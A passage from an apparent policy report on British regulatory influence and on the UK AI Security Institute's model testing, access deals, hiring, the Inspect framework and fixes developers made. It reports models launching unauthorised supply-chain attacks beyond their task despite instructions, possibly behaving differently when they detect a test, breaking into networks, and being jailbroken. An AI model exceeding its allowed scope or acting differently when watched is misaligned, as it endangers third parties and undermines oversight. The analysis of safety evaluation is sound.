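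In August Microsoft offered a different deal. Ubisoft, a French publisher, would acquire the streaming rights outside the EEA to Activision's existing games and any it released in the next 15 years. The CMA approved this in October, and the purchase closed the same day. Players in Brazil and Japan also benefited from the remedy, which Microsoft had designed to satisfy a British regulator.

Microsoft could not easily own Activision everywhere except in Britain, so it could not solve its problem with a separate British version. Digital products are generally easy to split between markets, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected mergers to be an exception, because the European Commission can block a worldwide merger if the companies have enough turnover in the EU. The CMA has a similar power. Its veto affected the entire $69 billion deal, so Britain's small share of the games market mattered much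 less. Closing the deal in defiance of the CMA would also have put Microsoft's large British business at risk.

The circumstances were unusually favourable to the CMA because it had a deadline and a transaction to block. A developer that trains a model in California with its own money needs nobody's permission. The CMA also settled for less than the outright ban it had first imposed.

Using such a power creates political problems at home. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly called the original decision "bad for Britain". In January 2025 the government replaced the head of the CMA because, Ritchie and colleagues report, it found the authority's growth proposals insufficient. They also suggest that fear of losing overseas investment may explain why Labour did not move faster on its promised AI law. Bradford's distinction between consumers and capital applies here, because Microsoft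 can build its next data centre in another country even though it cannot move British gamers abroad. A government that badly wants the investment may therefore leave its legal powers unused.

### The children's code

Britain's widest influence came from a code for the design of online services that children are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, wrote the code's 15 standards, which include high privacy settings by default and limits on techniques that push children to give up more data. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply.

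In the last weeks of that year, several large platforms announced changes for young users. Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16, and under 18 in some countries. YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers and made their uploads private by default, while TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening. The companies applied most of these changes well beyond Britain. The timing suggests that the code contributed, but the companies generally did not credit it, and American politicians were also pressing them over children's safety.

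The code succeeded where the encryption order failed partly because it required so little. Changing a default setting costs a company little, and one that protected British teenagers but not American ones would have had trouble explaining itself to American parents. Siegmann and Anderljung expected something similar of labels on AI-generated content, since a firm that has introduced them in one place may look dishonest if it removes them elsewhere. A state with a small market can therefore spread a rule abroad if following it costs firms little and limiting it to one country would embarrass them.

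The code also drew some of its influence from the EU. It explained what data protection law required for children, and Britain's version of that law came from the GDPR. A platform that followed the code was therefore also preparing for European regulators. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the American platforms on the EU's behalf, published similar principles in December 2021. The British regulator supplied the detail, but platforms faced the threat of large fines from both British and EU regulators.

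The standards then spread to American law. California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, openly modelled on the British code, and Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont later passed versions. Adoption into another country's law is the strongest grade of influence, at least in theory. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the Californian law as a breach of free speech, and a federal judge blocked it in September 2023, before it took effect. An appeals court narrowed that order in 2024, but the judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

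## The argument that expertise can replace market size

California's legislators did not copy the British children's code to gain access to the British market. They wanted rules of that kind, and a British regulator had already worked out the details. The case for AISI rests on a similar hope, that developers and other governments will use the institute's knowledge because they need it and lack it themselves. No single document makes the whole case, but it comes down to five premises:

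1. Governments and developers need to measure the dangerous things a model can do, and there are few accepted methods for doing so.
2. A state body can bring together technical skills and classified knowledge that private testers lack.
3. Developers gain enough from such a body's tests to allow them voluntarily.
4. Whoever supplies the measurements shapes the thresholds and standards that others build on them.
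5. Developers sell one model worldwide, so a fix made for one tester reaches every user.

The first two come from AISI's founding paper. DSIT was more cautious on the third, saying only that the institute's work would depend on access to developers' models and that the government would seek it. Fort (2024) discusses the fourth in a policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, and Tran (2026) makes a more political argument about it in *Brokerage in the Black Box*. The fifth is a version of Bradford's condition that a product should be costly to split by region. A repaired safeguard easily meets this condition, since a developer has little reason to keep selling the faulty version elsewhere.

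Together, the premises offer two routes to influence. AISI may find a weakness that the developer then fixes for everyone. This requires the developer's consent but no action by other governments. Or AISI may develop a method that other governments and standards bodies adopt. The second route is slower, but it could still partly work if a developer refused consent, because AISI can also develop methods on open-weight models.

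### Why the methods are unsettled

Nobody can predict a frontier model's behaviour from its design the way an engineer can use a bridge's plans to estimate how much weight it will bear. Tran says that even full access to a model's parameters may not reveal why it produced a given answer. Tools built to explain models' outputs can give different causes for the same output. A model may also get answers right for the wrong reasons. Tran mentions image classifiers that labelled huskies as wolves when the photographs had snow in the background. Testers therefore have to judge a model by its behaviour, which depends on how they set up the test.

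Testers have to choose which version of a model to test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers can use an unprotected version to find out what the model can do, and a safeguarded one to find out how hard it is to make the model do it. They could also work out an attack on a weakly protected version and then refine it against better protected ones. Readers can't conclude much from a model's score unless they know which version was tested.

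The work can also go wrong. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an investigation into one of its own incidents, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software the target relies on). The institute, though the best funded of its kind, was still learning how to supervise the models it worked with.

Formal standards bodies have not filled the gap. The main one for AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In August 2024, Fort counted 31 AI standards that the committee had published and 35 under development. But standards bodies had mostly worked on terminology and, more recently, risk management, and Fort found much less on measurement and product testing. Most of their work also covered AI in general rather than the safety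 of frontier models. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, so one published in 2024 would come up for revision in 2029, several generations of models later.

It seems clear that accepted methods are scarce, but how much governments need them depends on what they intend to do with the results. Tran compares AI with medicines, which regulators approve without fully understanding how they work. To do so, regulators require phased trials, disclosure and monitoring after sale. The comparison shows that measurement can partly make up for a lack of understanding. But a drug regulator that dislikes a trial result can keep the drug off the market. A government without that power over AI models can still use AISI's results to prepare its hospitals and banks, but it has less use for a precise threshold.

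### Hiring scientists into the civil service

A government needs people who can run these tests, and many of them could earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. They also expect to be hired quickly. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) noted that such candidates normally start work a week after applying.

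British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The commission, which regulates this hiring, can allow exceptions when the service needs them. In 2024 AISI asked for help, and the two bodies piloted "class approvals". The commission approves a type of job and a way of filling it, including technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI can then hire a small number of people on those terms. The department reports the appointments, and the commission publishes the more senior ones. After AISI strengthened its procedures, the commission raised the number of exceptions the department could make and offered the approach to other organisations.

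These appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing on a 24-month term. The rules therefore help more with hiring people quickly than with keeping them. The commission does not expect the shortage to be limited to AISI, and its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

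The AI Security Institute also needed a workaround on pay, so its technical jobs are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff, offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. This includes a "technical allowance" on top of base salary, which at the top level is £70,395, nearly half the total. In June 2026 the institute's *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000 for its most senior scientist, while its *Director AISI* offered at most £162,500 for the person who would lead the institute alongside that scientist.

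Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI pays less than the private sector, though they think it has recruited very effectively. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page advertises other benefits, such as freedom from product pressure, direct influence on policy and "pre-release access to multiple frontier models". This access links two of the argument's premises, because AISI's skills help persuade developers to grant it, and it helps AISI recruit skilled people. A long refusal by developers would therefore probably damage AISI's staffing as well as its tests.

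### What cleared staff can test

To judge how dangerous a model's answer to a question about building a nuclear weapon is, a tester has to know whether the answer is correct and whether it supplies a step that would otherwise be hard to find. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, and a company can't assess the answer without it.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the best-documented example, the company's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. For a year, NNSA staff tried to extract dangerous information from Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than, say, nuclear medicine, and kept its classification low enough that they could share the list with the company. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program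 that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones.

NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. NNSA confirmed that the results matched the labels it expected. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Real conversations were harder to classify. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Still, it gave Anthropic a safeguard based on knowledge the company could not have gathered on its own.

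An NNSA official told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for testing whether AI will share sensitive nuclear information (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). Officials tend to say this about their own agencies, but Anthropic also wrote that these risks would be hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

AISI has similar connections in Britain. Adam Beaumont, who served as its interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the UK government's *Interim Director* page. AISI also partners with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI worked with the security agencies to prepare for new threats, and that AISI said it had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and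 biological weapons. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the secret knowledge adds, because AISI says it cannot publish all its methods.

DSIT's claim that only governments can run such tests is slightly too strong. Governments often share secrets with private firms that have security clearance, and contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. But governments decide who gets clearance, so a private tester can have this knowledge only with a government's permission. Governments' advantage is largest for nuclear weapons and probably smaller for hacking, where private security researchers know a great deal. It is smallest for loss of control, since no government has secret records of AI systems that deceive their operators.

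Clearance also makes hiring harder. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, many of which need no vetting. But according to its careers page, the middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually ten. A researcher who arrives from Toronto may therefore work for years beside colleagues who know things she cannot be told. AISI can combine technical expertise with secret information only by building teams in which different people hold each.

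### From measurements to standards

Fort gives three reasons why safety institutes are well placed to shape standards. They have technical experts and the credibility of a government, they already work with one another, and they can bring together their country's companies and researchers. Formal standards bodies also offer mid-sized economies one advantage, because national delegations at ISO and IEC have equal votes whatever the size of their markets. However, only one organisation can represent each country, usually its national standards body, so an institute has to work as an adviser or get one of its experts nominated to a working group.

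Fort's quicker alternative is for institutes to agree standards among themselves and send them to ISO and IEC later. She suggests starting with the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in 2024, which are fairly like-minded and could revise the standards often. Other governments might then copy the standards, a version of the Brussels effect that Fort calls "the AISI effect". However, China and poorer countries might reject standards written by a small group of mostly rich countries.

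Fort expected the standards to spread especially if the participating countries made them binding. This condition matters because the group includes both the United States and the EU. If the standards spread because those two enforced them, market size would still explain much of their spread, and expertise would only shape what the rules said. Fort also thought that AISI would need a wider mandate and more staff before it could take on the job.

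### The swing-state argument

Tran offers a reason why a mid-sized state might matter even to the great powers. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's claims about AI, and governments increasingly treat the details of a model as a security secret. When nobody can settle a dispute by inspecting the model, authority passes to whoever runs the certificates, audits and disclosure rules that others trust. Tran argues that "technological swing states" can fill this role. These states have real technical capacity and useful links to both sides but cannot impose rules on either.

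Tran's three cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, and each represents a different strategy:

- South Korea delays and hedges. It is an American ally but sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. When American export controls threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there, it obtained waivers that let them keep receiving American equipment.
- Singapore works with each power on selected subjects. It published a framework for governing AI in 2019 and offers certification and auditing arrangements designed to fit several countries' rules.
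- India tries to change how others define the problem. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it steered the discussion of AI away from security and precaution and towards development and inclusion.

These cases give only limited support to the idea that testing expertise can replace a market. None of them involves a mid-sized state checking a frontier model on behalf of two rivals. South Korea's influence came from memory chips, and Singapore's came partly from undersea cables and data centres. Both had something that the great powers or their companies needed, so their position resembled that of a state with a large market. Singapore's certificates come closest to what AISI does. Tran says that the paper does not offer a fully specified causal account or assume that the three states planned their strategies.

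Britain is not among the cases because, although it has the technical capacity, it is much more closely aligned with Washington than the theory requires. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless think AISI could be an "honest broker", partly because neither AI superpower created it. It may be able to play that role between the United States and Europe, but Beijing seems less likely to accept the findings of an institute that works with British intelligence and keeps some of its methods secret. The classified knowledge that makes AISI useful to American developers also makes it less credible as a neutral inspector. American influence is a problem too, since the White House interrupted the institute's access to new models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

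### Expertise can move, and others can build it

Britain could lose its expertise more easily than its market, because its scientists can move to California and its consumers are unlikely to do so in large numbers. AISI's careers page already describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. The first head of the American institute, Elizabeth Kelly, also left and later joined Anthropic (Insurance Journal, 2026). When a developer hires a government's best tester, it gains expertise and weakens the institute that was going to test its models.

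Losing staff to developers does less damage if AISI can replace them. The institute keeps its software, test results and procedures, and it also hires people from developers. A former tester may persuade a new employer to adopt the institute's methods. Staff numbers and the quality of later work can indicate whether AISI is replacing the expertise it loses.

Competition from a larger state is a more serious problem. By May 2026, US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the centre would test those three companies' models in classified environments before release. The United States therefore has expertise, secret information and legal authority over the companies, even though its institute is much smaller than AISI.

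The usual reply is that two testers find more weaknesses than one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point about evaluation in general, and Anthropic has worked with both institutes. But that only shows that AISI is useful. If the American institute would have found the same weakness a week later, AISI has made very little difference. Records of which institute found what, and when, could settle this. In its 2025 account, Anthropic credits the vulnerabilities to government testers but doesn't say which institute found each one, so the account can't settle it.

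### Private evaluators

METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, a British firm, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people they work for. Both can test frontier models when developers let them, without a government having to set up an institute. Developers take such bodies seriously. Anthropic, for example, planned an independent review with METR after break-ins by its models in the summer of 2026.

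DSIT expected AISI to complement private evaluators, and wrote in 2023 that few private organisations were testing the most advanced models. That argument has weakened as the field has grown, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri now count American non-profits among AISI's competitors. Private evaluators are probably a good substitute for AISI in tests of deception or long software tasks, which require skill and computing power, but a poor one in tests that require classified knowledge.

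Private testers such as METR also lack a government's standing. A minister can take AISI's findings into a negotiation with another minister, and Fort thinks that being part of a government gives institutes credibility in setting standards. Whether this matters in practice is an empirical question. If foreign governments cite METR as readily as AISI, or if developers give private testers the same access and respond to their findings as they do to AISI's, then much of the case for a state body disappears outside national security.

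### Dependence on consent

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test future models has a reason to assess current ones leniently. It might choose easier tests, describe a serious weakness in mild language or leave it out of the published report. This could happen without any dishonesty, if staff who value a good working relationship give the company the benefit of the doubt each time. The 2023 decision to keep developers friendly makes this worry reasonable.

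AISI's defenders can point to the unflattering results it has published, including the weapons instructions, but these are weak evidence of rigorous testing because outsiders do not see the findings it kept private. They can also argue that a soft test would be worthless to a developer that wanted to find its own weaknesses. That is true for the developer's security team, but its marketing department might be satisfied with a soft test.

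A better check would compare AISI's results on closed models, which it needs the developer's consent to test, with its results on open-weight models, which it can test without consent. If AISI consistently reported fewer problems than other competent testers later found in closed models, but not in open-weight ones, a likely explanation would be that it had softened its findings on the closed models. Secret methods make this comparison difficult but not impossible.

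### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Imagine that AISI finds that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 2% to 6%. One government might want the model withdrawn because the risk has tripled, while another might want it kept available because 94% of novices still fail and the model helps thousands of biologists. They could agree on the measurement and still want different rules. Fort recognises this and includes safety thresholds among the standards that reflect the "risk appetite and values" of the countries involved.

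This objection is correct but incomplete, and no record of testing can refute it. A measurement does not contain a decision about acceptable risk, but it affects how people make that decision. In the example, a government that had only seen the novice's chance of success would probably set its limit in those terms. It might pay less attention to how much damage a successful novice could do, because nobody had given it a number for that. An institute that chooses what to measure can therefore influence which risks governments regulate, even if it has no say in how strict they are. The record can show whether other governments have adopted AISI's measures, but not whether their limits are right.

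## Whether testing changes what developers do

AISI can gain influence most quickly by finding a weakness that a developer then fixes for every user. The developer first agrees to a test and gives AISI a version of the model and a set amount of time to test it. AISI then sends the developer a private report, the developer decides how to respond, and either of them may publish an account. Outsiders usually see only the agreement and the published account, so they have to infer what happened in between.

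### What developers agree to

In December 2025 Google DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) also commits the company to joint research and to sharing more technical information, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum lasts 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force.

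The public wording does not define "priority" or specify how long before a release AISI receives a model, how long AISI may test it, or whether Google must respond to the findings. More detailed terms may exist in private, but the public ones were hardly more precise than the "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced two and a half years earlier.

Testing was also a small part of a wider deal. The same memorandum gives British scientists priority access to Google's research tools and includes plans for a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. It states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it bids for government contracts. But wanting these other benefits gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with Google.

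The research may matter as much as the testing. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list three topics: monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out to reach an answer), how a model can harm people's wellbeing while following their instructions correctly, and AI's effect on the economy. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* adds that the two sides will share data and ideas. Such research can influence a model while the developer is still building it, whereas a test just before release leaves time only for fixes.

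Other developers have made similar promises. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) says the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) said AISI had secured access agreements with "the major frontier developers".

### What the testers get

AISI's early access was patchy. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As many as 13 may therefore have been public before AISI tested them. The testers did not type classified information into the models, and they asked about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about the first could do the same for the second. Geoffrey Irving,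 then the chief scientist, said some experiments could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI had at the time.

By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, and its access had become deeper as well as more frequent. In 2026, for example, it tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber classifiers that normally block hacking switched off, so it could see how the model behaved without them.

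GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally exceeded them. The main weakness of the test was that the model may have detected the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

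OpenAI released the model in September, and AISI's results appeared later that month. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but said developers might also need to monitor such models and run them in sealed-off environments. The published findings do not cover what AISI told OpenAI before the release or whether OpenAI changed anything in response.

The time allowed for testing matters a great deal, but it is harder to establish than the kind of access. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's newest network test took 42.6 hours. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they need another round if the first one exposes a fault in the test. A team with one week could fit in three rounds of that length, but would have very little time left to read what the model had done.

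The public often first learns of a test from the system card, in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned AISI's work in the documents that accompanied o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the developer writes the card and chooses what to include. TIME found that AISI itself, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether the company had acted on them.

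### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI published much more about its test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of those tasks tests a single skill, but a real attack requires dozens of actions across several machines.

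For the second exercise, AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI gave each model access to the network and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI counted the steps each model completed, so the test could measure progress even if no model finished.

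Mythos Preview was the first to reach it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into that failure, since the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly attempted the industrial ones.

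A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the attempts were independent, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable versions could differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, since no model had completed that network before.

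AISI listed several ways in which its test networks were easier to attack than real ones. They had no defenders watching for intruders and little of the defensive software that companies normally use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, scores were still rising when the models reached their token limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better.

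AISI also had a collection of shorter cyber tasks, but it was becoming too easy for the best models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a much smaller token budget. A developer can't use a test to judge whether a new model is more dangerous than the last if both models pass it.

The newer version also shows a general weakness of pre-deployment testing, which is that developers keep changing a model after testers have seen it. AISI noted that a later version can be notably more capable without being a new release. A report on the April version would have understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic had by May.

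### What followed

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure the world's most critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. AISI had not yet published anything about the model. It may well have shared its results privately by then, since it later described the work as pre-deployment testing, but AISI does not attribute any decision by Anthropic to the test in either of its two posts. Anthropic had its own measurements and probably acted on those.

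The score also did not determine what a developer should do. Epoch AI reported the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Two companies with similar results could reasonably make different release decisions, particularly if their safeguards differed.

The government's response is easier to trace. AISI passes its findings to bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on security. In April AISI used the Mythos results to urge organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs. It also pointed them to an existing NCSC scheme. By May the NCSC had also published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

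A later test had a more direct effect. AISI had said in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy, so it built a hardened one, "Zero Energy", with an American security company. The NCSC helped review the design. In December, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. In a companion post, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up, and the centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

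Haigh also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The models had their safeguards disabled and faced no human defenders, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The advice still seems sensible, because revising a risk assessment is a small burden compared with a successful attack.

It is less clear how much AISI contributed to the measures that ministers announced in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described a plan to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, and amendments extending a cyber security bill to cover AI incidents and loss of control. The measures followed several cases in which models had hacked organisations during testing, and these incidents probably did more to persuade ministers than any test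 score. The measures prepare Britain for powerful models but do not require developers to change them.

### Fixes on record

The best evidence that developers act on AISI's findings comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's 2025 account of its work with the British and American institutes describes several fixes. One followed the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attack, which would have been more work than blocking the one example.

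OpenAI published a similar account the same month. AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological misuse safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI said some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers.

The official totals are vaguer. Beaumont wrote that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". Cavanaugh and Camilleri also report dozens, which they attribute to DSIT's 2025–26 annual report and to pre-deployment evaluations. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed a "large number" of vulnerabilities before release. Neither he nor Beaumont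 gave an exact count or said how serious the vulnerabilities were or what share the companies had fixed.

Beaumont also mentioned 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with Grey Swan, a security company. That number seems to be a count of successful attacks on AI agents in a public contest, and many of those could exploit the same flaw, so it is not comparable.

Safeguards have improved in some areas. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. The comparison does not show that AISI's earlier findings led to the improvement. The report also says that AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

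### Whether AISI has delayed a release

Repairing a safeguard rarely costs a developer much, but a developer that delays a release can lose revenue and its lead over rivals. A delay would therefore be much stronger evidence of influence. The UK government hints that testing has some influence on releases. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", and the AI Security Institute says that its access lets it support developers' "safety-related decisions", but neither gives an example.

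Beaumont's list of AISI's ten main achievements of 2025, Narayan's answer to Parliament and AISI's posts on Mythos Preview were all good opportunities to mention a delayed or cancelled release, but none of them does. Confidentiality might explain the omission, and there is no delay to see if a developer repairs a flaw in time for its planned launch. But the public case for AISI is based on repairs, and crediting it with holding back a model would require a named example.

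Some tests give a developer no reason to change its plans. AISI's test of Gemini Ultra found no significant risks that were previously unknown, according to two of TIME's sources. A result like that may reassure a government, but it isn't evidence that testing influenced the developer.

### Would the developers have made the fixes anyway?

Developers could have found many of these weaknesses themselves, since they employ their own people to attack their models. They also sometimes give AISI early or deliberately unprotected versions, in which a tester may find flaws that the company would have caught before release. But Anthropic restructured a whole set of safeguards, which suggests that it had missed something important.

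US CAISI might have found the same weaknesses. Anthropic's account does not separate the two institutes' findings, but OpenAI's does. OpenAI credits US CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day, and credits AISI with the reports on biological safeguards. In that case, AISI's work did not simply duplicate US CAISI's, though US CAISI could presumably have tested the biological safeguards if AISI had not existed.

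Private testers could also substitute for AISI. Isaac and Larter wrote that Google DeepMind also had Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode test its models, including Gemini 3. With so many people looking for weaknesses, someone else would probably have found the more obvious ones. AISI is harder to replace when a test requires classified knowledge or unusually deep access.

AISI has very likely led developers to fix some flaws sooner, and it is fairly likely that its work made a few models safer at release. Faster fixes matter because they give attackers less time to exploit a flaw. There is much less evidence that AISI has persuaded a developer to do anything it was reluctant to do. Companies already have good reason to fix flaws in their safeguards, whoever reports them.

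Better records would allow a firmer answer. Software companies commonly publish when a flaw was reported, who found it and when it was repaired. AISI and the developers could do the same after each repair, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. If they also recorded whether the company or another tester already knew of the flaw, outsiders could see how much AISI had added.

### Evaluators inside the companies

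In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go beyond occasional tests by embedding third-party evaluators in their companies. This was the first proposal in Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Like AISI's agreements, these pledges are voluntary, and the companies could later withdraw them.

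An embedded evaluator could remove some of the weaknesses of AISI's current position. It could follow a model through successive versions instead of testing one and hoping the next was similar. It might also see models that a company uses internally and has no immediate plans to release. If it had access to the company's own test results, it could tell whether an outside finding was new.

AISI has the skills for such a role, and its agreement with Google DeepMind already provides for shared data and ideas. The difficulty is that its evaluators would be officials of a foreign government, with close links to its intelligence agencies, and would continually see an American company's most valuable secrets. Developers could object, as they did to sharing model weights in 2023, that other governments would then want the same access. The US government might also object, since it had just asked developers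 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

A private evaluator or US CAISI would face fewer of these obstacles. AISI could still take part without placing its own staff in a company's offices in California. It could second a few people to a team led by a private evaluator, perhaps in London, where both companies have offices. Or it could design tests for the embedded evaluator to run, and receive only the results. The last arrangement would give AISI less information, though still a say in what the evaluator measured. It would probably be the easiest for the US government to accept.

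## Whether its methods become standards and law elsewhere

If an evaluator embedded in a developer ran tests that AISI had designed, the developer would be tested with AISI's methods without AISI staff being there. Other governments could adopt the same methods without any developer's agreement. The methods might reach them as software, through the network of safety institutes, through a standards body, or through a law or international agreement.

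A government has adopted an AISI method if its testers, or the companies it regulates, now do something the way AISI worked out. Praise for AISI in a policy paper is only a citation, and counting it as adoption would overstate how far AISI's methods have spread. AISI may also share the credit for an adopted method with others who had the same idea.

### Inspect

Anyone who tests a model needs software to give it tasks, record what it does and mark the results. If every team writes its own, two teams may get different scores for the same model because their programs differ. AISI wrote a program called Inspect and published the code in spring 2024, so anyone can use or change it for free.

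A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and their right answers, where these exist. The solver determines how the model works on the tasks, for example whether it has to answer at once or can take a hundred steps and use a web browser. The scorer marks the result, either against the right answer or by asking a second model to grade it. A tester can swap in a new model and leave the rest unchanged, so that the two models' scores are comparable. If the model needs to run programs, Inspect can confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Inspect also keeps a full log, so another team can check whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because the test was broken.

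In November 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) released dozens of ready-made tests, and in June 2026 it published a playbook describing the rest of its testing system. AISI suggests that other organisations use the playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. METR, for example, replaced its own testing software with AISI's Inspect for the January 2026 edition of its time-horizon measurements, which estimate the length of tasks AI models can complete. An organisation doesn't usually replace working software unless the new tool is better. Governments have also endorsed Inspect through the international network of institutes, whose ten members recommend it to outside evaluators along with Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore.

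Evaluators now commonly use Inspect, though it contains very few of AISI's judgements about risk. Someone could use it to run a demanding test of hacking skill, an easy one, or a test unrelated to safety. Inspect does make AISI's own tests easier to adopt, since a foreign institute that already uses it can run a newly published AISI test with little extra work.

### The network of institutes

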